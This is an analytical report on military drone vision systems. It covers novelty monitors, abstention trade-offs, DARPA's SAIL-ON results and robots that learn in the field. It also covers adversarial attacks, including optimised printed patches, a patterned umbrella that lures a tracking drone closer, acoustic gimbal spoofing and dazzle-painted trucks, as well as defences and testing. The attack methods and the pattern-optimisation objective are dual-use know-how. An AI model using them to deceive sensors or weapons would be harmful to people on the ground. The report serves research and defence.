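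An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. Developers train the network on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly and produce a high error. The error is a less accurate sign of unfamiliarity for inputs at the edge of the training data, so some engineers combine it with a distance score. It can also miss unfamiliar objects with little visible detail. For example, the network may rebuild a plain tarpaulin well even when it covers an unknown machine.

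Disagreement among several models, known as an ensemble, can signal unfamiliar input. Developers train the models separately on the same images, so they tend to agree on those images but can disagree on others. For example, three models might give an object howitzer scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.15. However, models with the same gap in their training data can make the same mistake, and five models need about five times as much computing as one. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles good enough for checks before release and for less critical systems, but not for most safety-critical systems in operation.

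Detecting unfamiliar objects that closely resemble familiar ones remains an open problem. General-purpose models can help. In one experiment that the review describes, a vision-language model given only the names of the unfamiliar classes detected these lookalikes with over 90% accuracy. This would work for a tractor, which someone could think to name in advance, but not for a machine that nobody has thought of. Monitors sensitive enough to catch small differences can also fail when the image is slightly noisy, as it would be through a dusty lens.

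The right response depends on why the input looks strange. In their review, Hodge and colleagues contrast a blurred road sign with a sign an autonomous car has never seen. Similarly, a drone can get a better image of a blurred howitzer by flying closer, but flying closer to a tractor won't help if the drone has no category for tractors. One novelty score can't separate these cases, so Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring several things at once. Each check takes time, though, and very few of the papers they reviewed report how long their methods take to run.

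### What abstention costs

Suppose a system meets 1,000 objects, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its monitor wrongly rejects 5% of the familiar ones and misses 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Then an opponent finds a way to raise the miss rate to 60%. The figures are invented:

| Situation | Abstentions | Needless abstentions | Objects acted on | Unfamiliar objects among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
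| 20% of unfamiliar objects missed | 125 | 45 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| 60% of unfamiliar objects missed | 85 | 45 | 915 | 60 (6.6%) |

The monitor removes 80 of the 100 unfamiliar objects but also causes 45 needless refusals. The last column is not a count of wrongful attacks, because the detector may still correctly label some unfamiliar objects, such as a howitzer under snow, and will mislabel some familiar ones.

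When the opponent interferes, the number of abstentions falls from 125 to 85, so the input can seem easier for the monitor to handle. But the share of abstentions that are needless rises from 36% to 53%. A crew that checked the rejected objects afterwards, but could not count the missed ones, could conclude that the monitor was too cautious and relax it while the opponent was still interfering.

When unfamiliar objects are rare, most alarms are false, as with the military trucks on the shared road. If 10 objects in 1,000 were unfamiliar instead of 100, the original monitor would abstain about 58 times, about 50 of them needlessly. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it, but they consider failing to detect unfamiliar input the more important error in safety-critical work.

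A monitor that checks every video frame can also raise too many false alarms. If it checked 30 frames a second and wrongly rejected 5% of them at random, it would interrupt 79% of approaches to a familiar target within the first second. Developers can require several rejections in a row before an interruption, but consecutive frames are so alike that an error in one tends to recur in the next.

### What the machine does instead

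A driverless car that meets something it can't interpret can usually slow down, pull over and stop. Stopping is dangerous on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, but elsewhere it makes a serious accident less likely and gives somebody time to help.

Suppose a small attack drone with a 20-minute battery has flown for 14 minutes to reach a tree line. Jamming has cut its radio link, and its monitor has just rejected a shape under netting as unfamiliar.

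The drone could circle and look from another angle, which may help if glare or a branch had obscured the gun. Circling drains the battery and gives soldiers below more time to shoot the drone down. If the shape still looks unfamiliar after five minutes, the drone must make the same decision with one minute of power left.

Referring a decision to a human requires a communications link, which this drone lacks, unlike one controlled over fibre-optic cable. Even with a working link, an operator may have only seconds to judge the picture.

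The drone can't abort by flying home, because the trip takes 14 minutes and it has only six minutes of flight left. It has to come down somewhere with a live warhead. A landing in a field leaves explosives for a farmer to find and electronics for the enemy to study, while self-destruction scatters fragments over whatever is below. Flying to an empty area that the crew chose beforehand is better, provided the drone can still determine its position, but jamming often disrupts satellite navigation too.

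Many robots fall back to a simpler mode. Hodge and colleagues describe designs that hand control to a basic safety controller when a short-range forecast shows danger, and newer designs that use a general-purpose AI model to work out a fallback on the spot. The drone's simpler mode might be to attack the last position an operator approved. That avoids relying on the classifier, but the howitzer may have left and people may have arrived there since.

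The least dangerous default for people on the ground is usually for the drone to hold fire and land somewhere empty, but its owner then loses the drone and perhaps misses a target. A better default, such as returning to base, has to be built in before launch. If the drone must always keep enough charge to return, it has to turn back after 10 minutes, which roughly halves its reach. Holding fire is not always the safer choice, since a ship's missile defence that doesn't fire at an unfamiliar incoming missile leaves the crew unprotected.

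The remaining option is for the machine to adapt so that it keeps working properly in the new conditions. The US military has funded research into this for years.

### SAIL-ON

In February 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme (DARPA, 2019). DARPA wanted ways to measure novelty, AI systems that would act effectively when they met it, and a demonstration on a military problem. USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020) describes possible uses ranging from disaster-relief robots to self-driving military vehicles. Work began in November 2019, was due to run until 2023, and is now complete.

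DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or their interactions. This definition covers changed rules and enemies with new goals as well as strange-looking objects. DARPA criticised earlier research in which the people building a system also invented the surprises used to test it. It therefore paid some teams to build software that generated novelty and others to build agents that had to cope with it, while a government team checked the results.

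The test domains included Monopoly, a Minecraft-like world and a simulated air strike. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes how the evaluators kept the novelties secret. They plugged in an agent that an outside team had built and did not reveal which novelty generator they used. The agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, and the evaluators also measured how much its win rate shifted. They occasionally released a few used novelties so that the teams could learn from them.

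*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one team's independently run Monopoly results. Each trial had 100 games against three standard computer opponents. The evaluators introduced a novelty during one game and kept it for the rest. It could be a new class of thing, a new attribute of an existing thing or a new way of representing it, in easy, medium and hard versions. These are some of the results:

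| Change to the game | Detection accuracy | Win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| New attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| New attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| New representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

Detecting a change and coping with it were different skills. The agent detected the hard new representation 32% of the time, yet it won more often than in the ordinary game. For the hard new class, its detection accuracy was higher, but its win rate fell to 29%, barely above the 25% that four equal players would average. The highest detection accuracy among competitors for that class was 24%, and their highest win rate was 43%. These figures date from about halfway through the programme, so later agents may have done better.

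*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store guarded by two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent succeeds while the missiles' range stays the same. When the range increases, the launchers shoot the jet down. Because the agent doesn't recognise that anything has changed, it keeps sending more aircraft, and they are shot down too. *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain*, a set of slides by Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022), explains that the agent planned its route on a risk map with the old missile range built in, so a path that looked safe on the map was within reach of the missiles.

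Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal a change that a monitor for strange images would miss, such as a launcher that looks the same but has a better missile. If the plan gave each aircraft a 90% chance of returning, three losses in a row should happen once in a thousand times, so seeing them strongly suggests that an assumption is wrong. A one-way attack drone can't make this comparison itself because it is destroyed in its first attack, so someone has to compare results across many flights.

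The scoring for this scenario gave an agent 1 for a win, 0.5 for an abort and 0 for a failure. An agent that maximises its average score would therefore attack whenever it estimated its chance of winning at above 50%. The listed measures include friendly casualties but not civilian ones, although one of the suggested novelties is a civilian town near the target. A weapon tuned to this score would not abort to protect the town unless the definition of a win already ruled out hitting it.

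### Learning on the job

Robots that keep learning after deployment tend to lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training changes weights that the whole network shares, so learning to walk on gravel can make a robot worse at walking on concrete. Forgetting gets worse when a model mistakes unknown objects for known ones. According to *Open-world machine learning* (2024), these misidentified objects damage the model's earlier knowledge as it learns more.

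Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, try to avoid this by freezing the main network and storing everything new in a separate memory. Most of the team, including the lead author, works for Skylark Labs, the company developing the system. Before deployment, people demonstrate each task, and the software stores each phase of the movement with the positions of the objects involved. In the field, the robot finds the closest stored movement and shifts or rotates it to fit the scene. It saves a new record when its confidence is low, the situation is near the edge of what an existing record covers, and its sensors confirm that the action worked. The system therefore uses confidence and distance scores that would make another system abstain to help choose what to learn.

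The researchers tested it on a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a quadcopter and an off-road vehicle. The missions included sweeping for improvised bombs, cutting a wire on an explosive device and following a convoy.

| Measure | Success before field learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skills | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Ten multi-step missions | 70.3% | 80.5% |
| Tasks, averaged over the five robots | 65.8% | 68.0% |

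The abstract gives the 13.9-point gain in skills, but the quadcopter's task success (last row) rose only from 71.5% to 73.9% in a test with 30 trials, repeated three times. Chance alone could easily move a result from 90 trials by five points. All five robots improved by about two points, which makes a small real gain more plausible, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. It is also inconsistent about whether the skill figures come from the standard test or from the varied conditions in which the robots learned.

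The evidence on forgetting is better but comes only from simulation, since Singh and colleagues did not check the physical robots for it. After learning in five environments in turn, the system lost an average of 0.5 points on earlier ones, compared with 11.4 for LoRA, a common method of retraining a model through a small set of added weights. Singh and colleagues also do not report whether the planning software ran on board during the quadcopter trials, as it would have to on a drone without a radio link.

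The method extends skills the robot already has, for example to a heavier shield or a path with denser weeds. The researchers say it does not cover entirely new kinds of situation, so the method would not have given the howitzer drone a category for tractors. They also say their examples do not imply autonomous selection or attack of targets.

The idea would be hard to apply to target selection because the robot learns only from confirmed successes. A gripper has force sensors that detect whether it is holding the bottle. An attack drone has no such check on what it hit, and the strike destroys it. If the fleet's software counted every hit as a success, mistaken strikes on tractors would train it to attack more of them.

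### A different machine from the one that passed

Before a safety-critical system goes into use, its developers often assemble a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues say that when conditions shift enough to require retraining, the developers must revise the stated conditions and the safety case, starting again from the specification. A robot that updates itself during a mission skips these steps. If a hundred drones each learn from their own flights, within a day they become a hundred slightly different systems that no reviewer has tested.

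The monitor may change too. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes software that predicts whether a camera-controlled car will stay on its track. When the images shift, the part that judges safety adjusts itself without anyone labelling new examples. In two simulations and a test with small physical cars, the software stayed accurate and raised substantially fewer false positives. This is an advantage over a fixed monitor that gradually stops working, but it means that both the machine and its monitor can come to differ from what the reviewers approved.

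Freezing the software preserves the tested system but not the conditions of the test, as Project Maven's trouble with Ukrainian snow showed.

An intermediate approach is to collect data in flight and retrain on the ground. Developers update one model, run it against a fixed set of old and new test cases, and send the same numbered version to every drone. Whether this is fast enough depends on how quickly the opponent adapts. If new camouflage appears every week and retraining and testing take two days, the fleet flies with outdated software for two days in seven. If retraining and testing take two weeks, the software is always outdated, and commanders will be tempted to skip the tests.

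Developers can also restrict which parts of a system may change. A drone could adapt its flight controls to wind or a chipped propeller while its target categories and threshold stay locked, and one proposed international rule would limit real-time learning that changes mission parameters. This separation is imperfect because a drone that learns to fly further on the same battery may reach a village that the tested version could not. The separate memory that Singh and colleagues use would at least let reviewers inspect each addition and delete the bad ones, which is much harder with altered network weights. But reviewers would have to do this after every mission, and Singh and colleagues have not yet measured how often the system stores a wrong record, which it could then keep reusing.

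## Deceiving sensors and software in the field

Unlike snow and dust, which also lower a detector's accuracy, an opponent looks for the conditions in which the detector does worst and can change tactics once the detector improves. Error rates from ordinary testing are therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform against someone who is trying to cause errors.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object, signal or scene that makes a model give a wrong output. Researchers have made such attacks work on real drones, though mostly small commercial ones at short range. Armies also use much older tricks, which are often cheaper and need no knowledge of the software.

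### Four ways to deceive a machine

A howitzer crew at a tree line could hide its gun from the camera with smoke, thick netting or a shed roof. This works just as well against a human pilot, and retraining the detector can't restore details the camera never captured.

An adversary could also present a decoy, such as a plywood howitzer in a nearby field. The camera would record the scene accurately, and the software would detect an object that does look like a howitzer. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. A missile that only compares overhead images might mistake a flat outline for the real thing, though a person standing beside it wouldn't.

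An adversary can corrupt the sensor signal by transmitting false satellite-navigation signals or shining a bright light into a lens. The software then receives bad data, even though the howitzer itself hasn't changed.

An attacker who exploits the learned model leaves the gun in view and the camera working, but adds a pattern that pushes the network's scores towards the wrong label, much as the crane's long boom did by chance. A person looking at the same picture would still recognise the gun, and might notice the odd pattern on it.

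Many real tricks combine several methods of deception. In 2023, tyres appeared on the wings of valuable Russian aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that with tyres on top of the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The tyres hide part of the outline and create a shape missing from the training pictures. Moore offered this as an example and gave no figures.

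### How an attacker chooses a pattern

Most attacks on a learned model solve the same mathematical problem. Write P for the pattern, x for a picture of the scene, t for a set of viewing conditions, and s for the detector's score for the object the attacker wants to hide. The attacker looks for the pattern with the lowest expected score:

P* = the P that minimises E[ s(x with P added, seen under t) ]

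E stands for the average over many pictures and many combinations of angle, distance and light. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how a small change to each part of the pattern would affect the score, change all the parts accordingly, and repeat. Training uses the same kind of calculation but adjusts the network's weights while the pictures stay fixed.

The averaging matters because a moving drone's view of the pattern keeps changing. Suppose one pattern lowers a score to 0.1 from directly overhead but leaves it at 0.8 from four other angles, while another lowers it to 0.4 from all five. The averages are 0.66 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides the object from all five angles, even though the first lowers the score much more in an overhead photograph.

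A pattern designed on a computer becomes less effective in the field. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, sunlight and shade change the colours again, and an oblique view squashes the shapes. Distance also removes detail. Through the wide lens described earlier, a poster 1.2 metres long on a car roof covers about six pixels at 100 metres and little more than one at 500, which is too few to show any pattern. A drone with a zoom lens would record more of the pattern, so a better camera can make this kind of attack easier.

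### What survives printing

Researchers noticed early on that printing and photographing an adversarial picture weakened its effect. Later groups made stickers that disrupted stop-sign recognition and cardboard patches that hid people from a detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first such tests on images taken from above.

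They designed patterns with full knowledge of a car detector called YOLOv3, printed them, and put them on or around three cars. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They also inserted patterns digitally into existing pictures, including random patterns that nobody had optimised. The table shows how far the detector's average score for a car fell:

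| Position of the pattern | Random, digital | Optimised, digital | Optimised, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Ground around the car, side street | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

In the car park, a random pattern produced more than half of the digital effect, so much of that effect came simply from covering the roof. Strips on the ground worked best in digital tests but worse than roof patterns once printed. Unlike a roof pattern, which moves with the car, the strips have to line up with it.

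A lower score hides the car only if it falls below the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still be detected after a 25% cut, which leaves it at about 0.68, but not after an 80% cut, which leaves it at 0.18. These cuts are averages over video, so the score may still pass the threshold in some frames, and a drone that circles for half a minute records hundreds of them.

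All eleven physical measurements in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom its results table cites, and the numbers of video frames match too. Although the paper appears to present a new physical test of the same detector, it should not count as independent confirmation that printed patterns work from the air.

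Woo and Lee's new evidence is digital. They measured mean average precision, a standard accuracy score that drops when a detector misses cars or draws false boxes. The score fell from 56% on clean pictures to 6% with an optimised roof pattern and 20% with a random one. Simulated bad weather alone lowered it to 34%.

They conclude that preparing a pattern for bad weather doesn't help the attacker. The cars' scores support this, because they fell less when the patterns had been optimised with simulated weather. But those patterns reduced detection accuracy more, in every position they tried. Accuracy is arguably the more relevant measure for an attacker who wants the car to go undetected, so the question remains open.

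### Attacking a model the attacker has never seen

Du and colleagues carried out a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the inner workings of the model. That knowledge is hard to get, but getting it is possible in a war where both sides collect each other's crashed drones. If the software survives the crash and the captors can extract it, they can design patterns to deceive that specific model.

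In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the target model's internal workings. Attackers often design a deceptive pattern against a substitute model and hope it also fools the real one. This sometimes works because networks trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. Many detectors also start from the same public model, which developers then train further on their own pictures.

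Fine-tuning an existing detector can leave it seriously vulnerable to attacks designed against the original. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, fine-tuned a public-style car detector on 780 pictures of one street. A pattern designed only against the original model cut the fine-tuned version's average confidence on cars from 0.96 to 0.36. A military developer who adapts a civilian detector may therefore give opponents a free and useful substitute on which to develop attacks.

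Attacks transfer much less dependably between models with different designs. Du and colleagues note that attacks made for YOLOv2, an earlier version of their detector, worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, which is built differently, and vice versa. Each network has its own peculiarities, and an attack optimised against only one network will exploit them. Attackers can design a pattern against several models at once, which usually makes it more general but less effective against any one of them.

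### Drawing a drone closer with an umbrella

Some drones follow a person at a fixed distance, for filming or for police surveillance. A tracker draws a rectangle around the person in each frame, and the flight software moves the drone to keep the rectangle the same size. If the rectangle shrinks, the software moves the drone closer, as it would if the person had walked away.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this with a patterned umbrella. When the person opens it towards the drone, the tracker's rectangle shrinks onto a small part of the fabric. An object's length in a picture is proportional to its real length divided by its distance, so, ignoring the difference in size between umbrella and person:

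new distance = old distance × (length of the false rectangle ÷ length of the original one)

If the rectangle shrinks by half, a drone 12 metres away has to move in to 6 metres to restore the rectangle's size. The pattern must keep working as it fills more of the picture, so the researchers optimised it over a simulated approach.

The researchers tested the umbrellas against four trackers whose workings they knew, and the umbrellas brought the drone within 6 metres in every run but one. On two of the trackers, they also tried patterns optimised for the whole approach. These brought the drone within half a metre every time, which the simpler patterns never did. In these tests, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and continuing until the rectangle regained its original size. That is a reasonable test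 of the tracker, but it leaves out wind, momentum and any safety features in the flight software.

The tests on commercial drones are more convincing because the drones flew themselves and the researchers did not know how their trackers worked. Each drone made ten flights:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
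| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Nine metres is within range of a net gun, and the researchers used one to capture a Mini 4 Pro in a demonstration. Ten flights per drone give only rough estimates. A result of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 85%.

Only one of Xie and colleagues' umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, possibly because its pattern happened to resemble a standing person. In digital tests, patterns optimised for the whole approach scored an average of 54% against the tracker they were made for, compared with 34% for the simpler versions. Against other trackers they scored only 4%, compared with 13% for the simpler versions, because they had been fitted more closely to one model.

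The method threatens observation drones more than attack drones, because a one-way attack drone already flies toward its target. Consumer drones follow people from within about 20 metres, while a military observation drone may watch from much further away.

### Making a camera switch targets with sound

Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that cancels out the drone's movements. The gimbal relies on a gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation with a tiny vibrating mass. Sound can shake this mass so that the sensor registers rotation that isn't happening, and the motors then turn the camera to compensate.

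*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to move a camera's gimbal and mislead its tracker. Trackers generally rely on objects moving only a little between frames. If the whole view swings sideways, a bystander can end up where the software predicted the target would be, and the tracker may follow the bystander from then on. The researchers first measured how an identical gimbal responded to sound. During the attack, a computer with its own view of the scene calculated which way to push the camera.

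In simulation, they tested five trackers on models of two commercial gimbals, with 108 trials for each combination. The tracker switched to the wrong person or vehicle in 75.0% of trials, and either switched or lost its target in 93.6%. Without the sound, each tracker switched in at most 11% of trials, or at most 18% in strong, gusty wind.

They then ran ten real trials per tracker with a drone on a bench, and tested the built-in tracker of a commercial drone in flight, which they left unnamed at the maker's request. In flight, the tracker switched targets in 60% of trials and either switched or lost its target in 80%. The paper's overall figure of 95.5% is higher because it averages this one flight result with ten sets of bench results.

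The flight test also gave the attackers a large advantage. The drone hovered at about five metres with a sound device and a motion sensor already attached to its camera mount. Attaching these to an enemy drone would require access to it before its mission, and anyone with that access could sabotage it in simpler ways. A separate speaker worked through the air in bench tests, but the researchers did not try this on a flying drone. The tests show that a real product has this weakness, but not that soldiers could exploit it from a distance in the field.

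Trackers designed to be more robust did not resist the attack. One that compensates for camera movement switched targets more often than its simpler counterpart, and one designed to ignore similar-looking distractors switched in about 95% of simulated trials. Li and colleagues suggest that a tracker that holds on to objects well will also hold on to the wrong one, whereas a weaker tracker would lose both. Raising the frame rate from 30 to 60 frames a second reduced the number of switches because the camera turned less between frames.

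### Russia's striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white markings began to circulate on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two makes of heavy truck, Ural and KAMAZ, and at least two designs, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and another with leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres.

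The designs resembled the dazzle paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. That paint made a ship's course and speed harder for a submarine crew to judge through a periscope, but it did not hide the ship. On a truck, the designs were probably meant to stop software from classifying the vehicle at all.

The deception was probably aimed at the drones that Ukraine was sending against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that civilians also use. They included the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. Its software can flag objects, an operator reportedly chooses one, and the drone then attacks it by itself. Some experts suspect that the Hornet can also choose targets alone, but a spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes.

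If the operator does choose the target, the painted stripes would have to work before that choice is made. One person watching several drones depends on the software to flag a truck. If the stripes keep the truck's score below the threshold, the software may never flag it, and the operator may be looking at another screen as it passes.

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, said that patterns missing from a drone's database would "certainly have an effect" on its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushed the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resembled the training images. A drone with a novelty monitor might be even easier to deceive this way, because the monitor could stop it from attacking a striped truck.

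There were good reasons to doubt the paint's usefulness. Newdick points out that people can spot the painted trucks far more easily than plain green ones, so the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see them, even through a camera. He adds that it may not affect infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise says the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, whether the drone also uses a thermal camera, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

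The paint could even help the attacker. On the shared road in the earlier example, more than half of the flagged trucks were civilian. If developers trained the software to recognise the stripes, and no civilian truck had any, every truck it flagged for its stripes would be military. Russia could remove this distinction by painting civilian trucks too, but that would put their drivers at great risk.

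Humphreys expected any one design to work only briefly. Developers would need thousands of pictures of painted vehicles to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the paint, so that it would need retraining again. The swirling design may already have been such a change, or a different painter may simply have preferred it.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the stripes' effect. Newdick wrote that their effectiveness remained to be seen, and Brave1 declined to discuss specifics. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys's own Radionavigation Lab, goes further and reports that experts "confirm" that such patterns can confuse optical systems, but it relies on the same press comments and adds no test. A useful test would film the same trucks with and without paint, from the same distances, and run the drones' actual software on both sets of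 footage. Counting burnt-out striped trucks would not show whether the paint works, because nobody outside the Russian army knows how many striped trucks were on the road.

### What happens when a deception works

When a weapon fails to detect its target, the side that launched it is usually the one harmed. If a Ukrainian drone passes over a striped truck, the truck goes on to deliver shells that land on Ukrainian trenches. If a ship's missile defence misses even one incoming object, the crew can be killed.

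Decoys make an attacker waste weapons. Suppose a field contains 10 howitzers and 30 decoys, and the software is equally likely to accept either as a target. Three-quarters of the attacking drones will hit decoys. If 40 drones attack at $6,000 each, the attacker spends $180,000 of the $240,000 total on decoys. The drone crews also lose time, and decoys placed beside a village draw explosions to it.

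The most serious outcome is a strike on civilians or friendly forces. Banshee provides the closest experimental evidence, because the trackers it tested switched from one person to another. The two people on the bench test's screen stood only about three metres apart, so an explosive warhead might have injured both even without the switch. The switch would matter more if it happened earlier, while the drone was still following its target, and the two people then went different ways. None of the drones in these experiments carried a weapon.

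Successful hiding can also endanger civilians indirectly. If painted trucks start to score below the threshold, commanders may lower the threshold to catch them, and the system will then mistake more objects for targets. An army that moves ammunition in bakery vans gives its enemy a reason to treat bakery vans as targets, whether or not the law permits the disguise.

### Training on attacks

Developers can train a detector on altered objects so that it still recognises them. In the usual approach, adversarial training, they create the most damaging patterns they can find and train the detector on those. This can be unstable, and it needs a lot of data, which is a problem when labelled images are scarce.

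Wang and colleagues tried something simpler. They blacked out the background in some training pictures and put patches of random noise on the cars, so that the detector had to rely on the rest of the car. They tested the result on 63 pictures from the side street that Du and colleagues had filmed. The figures are average confidence scores, and higher is better for the defender:

| Detector | No pattern | Pattern made for the original model | The same pattern, printed | Pattern made for this detector |
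|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The last column shows the hardest test, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it. Three other defences scored between 0.14 and 0.30 there, so the average of 0.62 is a large improvement. That average is also above the usual threshold of 0.5, but the scores had a standard deviation of 0.20. If they followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would fall below the threshold.

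When the researchers varied the attack, the most effective version lowered the average to 0.48. The defence also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in unfamiliar conditions. On blurred pictures of fast-moving toy cars without any pattern, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95. Toy cars are a crude stand-in for traffic, but the result suggests that protecting against one problem can make another worse.

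All the tests concerned cars altered to avoid detection. A detector that recognizes more altered vehicles might also mistake more decoys for real ones, which this experiment can't rule out. Developers also train detectors only on the attacks they can think of, which is one reason to employ red teams such as DARPA's SABER.

### Combining sensors

Paint that confuses an ordinary camera may do nothing to a thermal one. The benefit depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose that, against painted trucks, the ordinary camera flags 30% of military vehicles and the thermal camera 80%. They wrongly flag 2% and 5% of civilian trucks, and their errors are independent. On the shared road, with 100 military and 4,900 civilian trucks, these invented rates give:

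| Rule for flagging a truck | Military trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Share of flagged trucks that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either camera is enough | 86 | 338 | 20% |
| Both cameras must agree | 24 | 5 | 83% |

Classifying a truck as military when either camera identifies it as one defeats the paint but puts far more civilians at risk. Requiring both cameras to agree protects civilians, but it lets the Russians hide most of their trucks by deceiving just one camera. No rule for combining the cameras' results gives both the best detection and the best protection for civilians. Assuming that the cameras make errors independently is also optimistic, since military and civilian trucks of the same model have similar engines and may look alike in infrared.

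Under the stricter rule, a decoy has to deceive both cameras, so it would need to give off heat as well as look right. That makes decoys more expensive but still possible. A second camera also adds weight and cost to a drone whose main attraction is being cheap enough to lose.

### Checking for consistency over time

An attack may leave traces across a series of frames. A rectangle around a walking person shouldn't suddenly become square, and a truck shouldn't disappear and reappear. Software can raise an alarm when this happens.

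Xie and colleagues tested several such checks. One, PercepGuard, examines whether a rectangle changes shape and position as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against their basic umbrella pattern. When they redesigned the pattern so that the false rectangle kept a person's proportions, alarms fell to 2.8% and the attack was barely weaker.

Another check compared the person's pose between frames. The redesigned umbrella set it off 52% of the time, but an ordinary umbrella did so 66% of the time. Users would soon switch off an alarm that ordinary umbrellas trigger more often than the attack does. Gradual attacks are also hard for such checks to catch. In Banshee, the trackers' confidence stayed about the same before and after they switched targets.

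These checks can still make attacks harder, particularly if the opponent doesn't know which ones a drone uses. That secrecy may last only until the opponent captures a drone. Checks also take time, and a drone has little of it in the last two seconds of its dive.

### Retraining often

The natural response to new paint patterns on vehicles is to retrain recognition software frequently, and Ukraine has an unusual supply of recent footage for this. Simulated images could speed up retraining, because software can add stripes to thousands of virtual trucks before anyone has photographed many real ones. But a soldier can repaint a truck in an afternoon. Newdick relays Moore's concern that programmers could spend a lot of time on computer vision and gain little once the pattern changed again.

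Developers might do better to train detectors on many patterns at once than to retrain them for each new one. In Wang and colleagues' work, training on random patches helped the detector against patterns it had never seen. However, this may not work as well against the Russian paint, which covers nearly the whole truck, while a patch on a roof leaves most of the car visible.

Fresh footage also brings risks. The enemy controls what its vehicles look like and can stage scenes for the drones to record, which is one way to poison training data. People labelling the footage in a hurry may mistake a striped decoy for a striped truck.

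Each new version must also still reject what the old one rejected. De Cubber gives the example of a detector trained on military buses, which should not also detect school buses. If developers teach the software that bold stripes mark an army truck, they need to check how it classifies a road-maintenance lorry before the paint changes again.

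## What testing before deployment can establish

After training a detector to recognise striped army trucks, a developer can test it in an afternoon on thousands of stored pictures of road-maintenance lorries. Those results won't show whether the detector will mistake a real lorry for an army truck when a shaking camera films it on a wet road at dusk. Armed forces use several kinds of test to estimate how a system will perform in such conditions.

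### From the laboratory to the test range

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the system. They run the detector on stored images, then the flight software on a bench, then the whole drone over a test range. Because they control the conditions and can change one thing at a time, they often learn why something failed.

Operational testing runs the system in conditions as close as possible to real use, preferably with ordinary soldiers as its crew. It can expose faults in how parts work together, even when each part passed its own tests, like the communication breakdowns behind the Navy's drone-boat accidents. It is slow and expensive, so there are never many trials.

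Simulation allows far more trials than live testing. A computer can fly 30,000 approaches overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out beside a truck. But the simulator contains only what its programmers put in. The patterned strips that Du and colleagues laid around cars worked much better in digital tests than when printed, so testers still need live trials to check the simulator.

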